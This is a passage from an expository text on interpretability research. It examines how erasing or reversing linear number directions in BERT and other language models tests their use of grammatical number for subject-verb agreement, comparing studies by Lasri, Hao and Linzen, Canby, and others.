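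BERT's vectors contain this kind of redundancy. Tucker and colleagues split the 768 numbers at layer 4 into two halves and estimated how much information each half carried about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The halves carried 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the whole vector carried only 2.7, so most of this information was in both halves.

Their remedy is to hide random entries of the vector while training the probe, so that it learns to use every copy. With these "dropout probes", they found that a version of BERT trained to answer questions uses sentence structure, although earlier work with ordinary probes had found no sign of this. They found no effect, even with dropout probes, in two versions trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

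INLP largely solves the problem of linear copies by repeatedly training a probe and projecting out its direction. Let a be +1 for singular and −1 for plural, and let the vector be (a, a). If the first probe uses only the second entry, projecting out its direction leaves (a, 0). A new probe can still predict number from the first entry, so INLP runs another round, which leaves (0, 0). The result is the same if the first probe uses only the first entry.

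But this works only for the kind of word the probes were trained on. The claim that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs is based on finding no drop in the cross-tests. A verb projector makes number unreadable in verbs, but it may not do so in nouns.

Suppose that nouns carry number in two encodings, A, which only nouns have, and B, which they share with verbs. The noun projector removes both from a noun, while the verb projector removes only B. The expected results at the noun depend on what BERT reads there:

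| What BERT reads at the noun | After the noun projector | After the verb projector |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | Accuracy falls | No change |
| Only B | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Both, and either is enough | Accuracy falls | No change |

Lasri and colleagues found that accuracy fell after they applied the noun projector but didn't change after they applied the verb projector. This rules out the second row, so BERT doesn't depend solely on a shared encoding when it reads a noun's number. The result doesn't distinguish the first row from the third, and the paper's claim that BERT relies on "disjoint sub-spaces" requires the first. Erasing A from nouns while leaving B in place could distinguish them. Accuracy should fall if BERT reads only A, and stay about the same if B is enough.

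The explanation in the third row is more plausible in the lower layers, where the verb direction carries some information about noun number. It is less plausible from about layer 6 onward, because the noun and verb directions are mostly at right angles there. Erasing number at the noun still lowered accuracy at layers 6 and 7, so the case for separate encodings is strongest at those two layers.

The finding that the mixed projector did not affect the masked verb has the same weakness. Its probes learned from nouns and visible verbs, so INLP may have stopped while number was still readable in masked verbs.

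Some evidence that BERT encodes number differently in different kinds of words doesn't depend on finding no drop after erasure. Amini and colleagues used their Spanish sentence pairs to measure how changing number moves the vectors of different words in multilingual BERT. Nouns and adjectives moved in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.88, but the cosine between nouns and determiners such as "el" was only 0.59. They relate this to the number paper's finding about nouns and verbs, although they didn't measure verbs. The directions alone also don't show which encodings the model uses.

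## Reversing number instead of erasing it

Erasing number may force BERT to guess the verb, but other damage might lower its accuracy just as much. Reversing number allows a more specific prediction. If BERT uses the number information at "boy" and researchers change it from singular to plural, BERT should choose "go" where it had chosen "goes". Damage that leaves BERT guessing can't explain accuracy near zero, because a model needs information about number to get nearly every verb wrong.

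### From a projection to a mirror image

Reversal starts from the same directions as INLP. Let b₁ to bₖ be those directions, scaled to length 1, and let λⱼ = h·bⱼ be the value of a vector h along bⱼ. The changed vector is

h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ)

In the earlier example, with θ = (3, 4) and r = (2, 1), there is one direction, b = (0.6, 0.8), and λ = 2. Setting α = 1 subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and gives (0.8, −0.6), the same result as INLP. Setting α = 2 subtracts twice as much and gives (−0.4, −2.2). The probe's score goes from 10 to −10, so it now classifies the word as plural by the same margin as it had classified it as singular. The part of the vector at right angles to θ stays the same.

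Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of reversal, called AlterRep, in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. Their version pushes a vector to a chosen side of every probe's dividing line, whichever side it started on. They applied it to clause boundaries, not number. In "The skater the officers love ____ happy", the verb should agree with "skater", but if BERT treated the gap as part of the clause about the officers, the verb should agree with "officers". BERT encoded the boundary in every layer, but only changes in the middle layers affected the verb as English grammar predicts.

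### Reversing number in BERT

Hao and Linzen tested number reversal on sentences with a clause between the subject and the verb, such as "The author that the teachers admire ____ happy", where BERT had to choose between "is" and "are". They ran INLP on the vectors of subject nouns to find eight directions, then reversed number along them with α = 5, either at every position in a layer or only at the subject.

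BERT chose the correct verb 91.7 percent of the time before the intervention. Reversing number at every position in layer 8 made it choose the wrong verb 84.6 percent of the time. With number reversed only at the subject, it still chose the correct verb 57.5 percent of the time, so by layer 8 other positions also encode the subject's number.

How widely BERT distributes the subject's number depends on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire", only "author" shows the subject's number, and reversing it there in any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers", the verb "admires" shows it too, and reversing the number had no effect, whether in "author" alone or in both words. Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT distributes the number over further positions when more than one word shows it. Reversing both words may also have failed because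 the directions they used came from nouns. If BERT encodes number differently in verbs, as Lasri and colleagues concluded, those directions may not have reversed the number of "admires".

In layers 10 to 12, reversing number along the noun directions had no effect, even when done at every position. Hao and Linzen suggest that they could no longer find number at the subject with INLP in those layers. But Lasri and colleagues could decode number from nouns in every layer with their probes, so it seems more likely that INLP did identify the noun's number and that BERT uses different directions at the verb. When Hao and Linzen used directions found at the verb's position, reversal at layer 12 cut accuracy to 7.6 percent, even though they changed only the representation of the masked verb.

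These results confirm much of what Lasri and colleagues found by erasure. BERT uses a linear encoding of number, needs it at the noun in the early layers and at the verb in the last layers, and at the verb doesn't use the directions that encode number at the noun. Lasri and colleagues placed the end of the transfer before layer 8, but Hao and Linzen found that number stays tied to the subject until layer 9 if nothing else in the sentence shows it. Wikipedia sentences often contain other clues to number, which may explain the difference.

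Hao and Linzen repeated the experiment on 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting weights and got similar results. They warn that their sentences follow a uniform template, and that word associations or the wider context might also influence the verb in ordinary text.

### How much a strong reversal proves

With α = 5, the vector in the example becomes (−4, −7) and the probe's score goes from 10 to −40. The word is now four times as plural as it was singular, which is probably more extreme than any real noun. Hao and Linzen also tried α = 2 and α = 3, and two or four directions instead of eight. These settings produced the same pattern with weaker effects, and they reported results for the strongest setting.

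The strength of the intervention matters because a large enough change to a minor encoding can make it look decisive. Suppose BERT's preference for the singular verb is the sum of two signals, 0.7 from an encoding that the researchers missed and 0.3 from the one they found. The table shows what happens when they change only the one they found.

| Intervention | Total preference for singular | Verb |
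|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 | Singular |
| Erasure (α = 1) | 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 | Singular |
| Reversal, α = 2 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | Singular |
| Reversal, α = 5 | 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 | Plural |

In this simple model, reversal with α = 2 changes the verb only if the encoding supplies more than half of the preference, but with α = 5 more than one fifth is enough. The 84.6 percent is therefore good evidence that BERT uses the number information in these directions, but weaker evidence for Hao and Linzen's further claim that the linear encoding entirely determines the verb.

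To check for side effects, the researchers reversed the same eight directions in words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted those words as well as before, whereas reversing eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by 52.8 on average. The random reversals did so much harm partly because α = 5 is a strong setting. A vector's component along eight random directions out of 768 is on average about a tenth as long as the vector, so subtracting five times that component moves the vector by about half its length. Reversing the number directions may be harmless in words like "near" simply because those words have small values along them. The test also doesn't show what a strong reversal does to the other information in a noun.

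A safer way to reverse number is to copy the value from a real sentence. In the example, the plural noun (−2, 0) has the value −1.2 along b. Giving the singular noun (2, 1) this value moves it to (0.08, −1.56), where its probe score is −6, the same as the plural noun's. Guerner and colleagues did something similar in GPT-2 and Llama 2 and controlled the verb's number almost completely, so reversal can work without extreme values, at least in the last layer of those models.

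### Scoring erasure and reversal on the same sentences

Canby and colleagues compared the two interventions on BERT, using sentences from the Linzen dataset and changing only the vector of the masked verb. They trained separate validation probes on other sentences to check what each intervention had done. These probes take the changed vector and give a probability for singular and for plural.

Completeness measures how close these probabilities come to the goal. A perfect reversal should make the probe give the opposite number a probability of 1. A perfect erasure should make it give each number 0.5, and if p is the probability it gives to singular, the score is

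completeness = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

Selectivity measures how little the intervention changes the probe's prediction of another property, here the number of a non-subject noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low. The table gives the results for BERT's final layer. FGSM is a non-linear method that nudges the vector until a small neural network predicts the opposite number from it.

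| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (erasure) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep (linear reversal) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (non-linear reversal) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that after INLP, the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 83 percent on average. AlterRep used the same trained classifiers as INLP, so the difference in results comes from using them to reverse number instead of erasing it. At most strengths, AlterRep also reduced BERT's agreement accuracy from 98.6 percent to almost zero.

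Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure itself may cause INLP's low score. Reversing the number of "boy" should give something like the vector of "boys", but no English sentence contains a version of "boy" with no number. The validation probe was not trained on such vectors, so its output may be a poor guide to what they contain. The same worry applies to BERT, which did not process such vectors in training either.

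English does have something close to a noun without number, though. In "The sheep ____ to the movies", the subject could be singular or plural. If validation probes gave about 50 percent to each number at the masked verb in such sentences, but not after INLP, it would be harder to blame the result after INLP on unfamiliar input.

The scoring could also penalize a perfect erasure. About 70 percent of the subjects in the data are singular, so a probe with no other information might assign singular a probability of 70 percent. The erasure's completeness would then be 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Canby and colleagues defend the 50 percent target because neither BERT nor the probe has been retrained on erased vectors, so neither could have learned to use that proportion. The target is reasonable as a definition, but it makes 0.33 hard to interpret as the share of number information that INLP removed.

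No method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep scored best in layers 10 to 12, while the non-linear reversals did better in layers 1 to 9. Canby and colleagues think BERT may encode number less linearly in the earlier layers. But they tested only the masked verb, where Lasri and colleagues found that erasing number before layer 9 had little effect. At the noun, Hao and Linzen's linear reversal worked very well in those early layers.

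### When singular is the default

Erasure leaves a word with no number only if the model marks singular and plural in the same way. Solinsky and Pakhomov found signs that newer models don't. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each vector as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. In Pythia-70M, nearly all the noun features that affected the verb were strong on plural nouns and weak on singular ones. The model seems to produce singular verbs by default unless a plural subject suppresses that default. Some other features also marked plural nouns, but changing them had no effect on the verb, so they are clear examples of spurious encodings.

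They also swapped feature values between matching singular and plural sentences in Pythia and two larger models. The table shows the results for the strongest feature in each model's input layer, in sentences like "The man that the dog sees". A value of 1 would mean that swapping this one feature made the model's verb preference match its preference in the other sentence.

| Model | Plural marking removed | Plural marking added |
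|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Removing the plural marking had the larger effect in Pythia and Gemma, as a singular default would predict, but not in Llama.

If BERT treated singular as the default, an erasure result would mean something different. Suppose singular nouns have the value 0 along the number direction and plural nouns the value 4. Setting the value to 0 leaves singular nouns unchanged and makes plural nouns singular, so BERT would get agreement right for singular subjects and wrong for plural ones. Its accuracy on the Linzen sentences would fall to about 68 percent, the share with singular subjects, which is close to its actual accuracy after erasure at the noun. The drop would still show that BERT uses the encoding, but the errors would come from BERT confidently treating plural subjects as singular rather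 than from uncertainty about the number of every subject.

The reversal experiments suggest that BERT doesn't encode singular as 0, at least at the masked verb. If it did, reversing singular would change nothing, since −0 is still 0, and accuracy could never fall much below the share of singular subjects, about 70 percent in Canby and colleagues' data. AlterRep reduced accuracy almost to zero, so singular must have a nonzero value with the opposite sign from plural. For the noun, the simplest check would be to report accuracy after erasure separately for singular and plural subjects.

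### One direction in many models

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for the directions that matter for agreement in six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). He did this without a probe, by searching for directions along which the vectors vary a lot and which also strongly affect the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". In each model, he found one such direction in a late layer, at the last word before the verb.

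He tested it on phrases like "The key to the cabinets", where the second noun always differed in number from the subject. His score is the probability that a model prefers plural verbs more strongly after a phrase with a plural subject than after one with a singular subject, so guessing gives 0.5. The six models scored 0.81 to 0.93 before any change, 0.10 to 0.24 after he removed the direction, and 0.02 to 0.09 after he reversed it. Reversing it raised one model's probability of "are" after "The key next to the cabinets" from 6 to 75 percent.

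The scores after removal are far below chance, so erasure doesn't always push a model towards guessing. With the subject's number gone, the models probably made the verb agree with the other noun, which always gave the wrong verb form here. An erasure score therefore depends on what else in the sentence could guide the verb, and a very low score doesn't necessarily mean the intervention reversed anything.

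A second task in the same study shows how reversal can detect an encoding that erasure misses. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Schiffman found a small set of directions at the last word that controlled this choice. Reversing them made all six models choose the wrong name almost every time, but removing them left scores of 0.80 to 1.00. The models evidently had the information elsewhere too, which is the redundancy that Tucker and colleagues warned about. If these directions supply 0.7 of the preference for "Mary" and another source supplies 0.3, removal leaves 0.3, which is still enough to choose "Mary", while reversal with α = 2 leaves −0.4.

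Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, studied number agreement in twelve languages and four models. They trained a single direction to change the verb, then copied the model's values along it from one real sentence to another, such as from "The men near the cabinet" to "The man near the cabinet". Because of this training, success in the same language is not surprising, but a direction trained in one language also changed the verb in others, significantly more than in control tests that used unrelated words as answers or a different task. The effect was stronger between languages with similar grammar.

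The swap also carried over from "is" and "are" to "has" and "have", so the direction seems to represent more than a preference for particular words. The swap worked at the subject in early layers, then at the words in between, and finally at the last word before the verb in later layers. Lasri and colleagues found a similar route in BERT.
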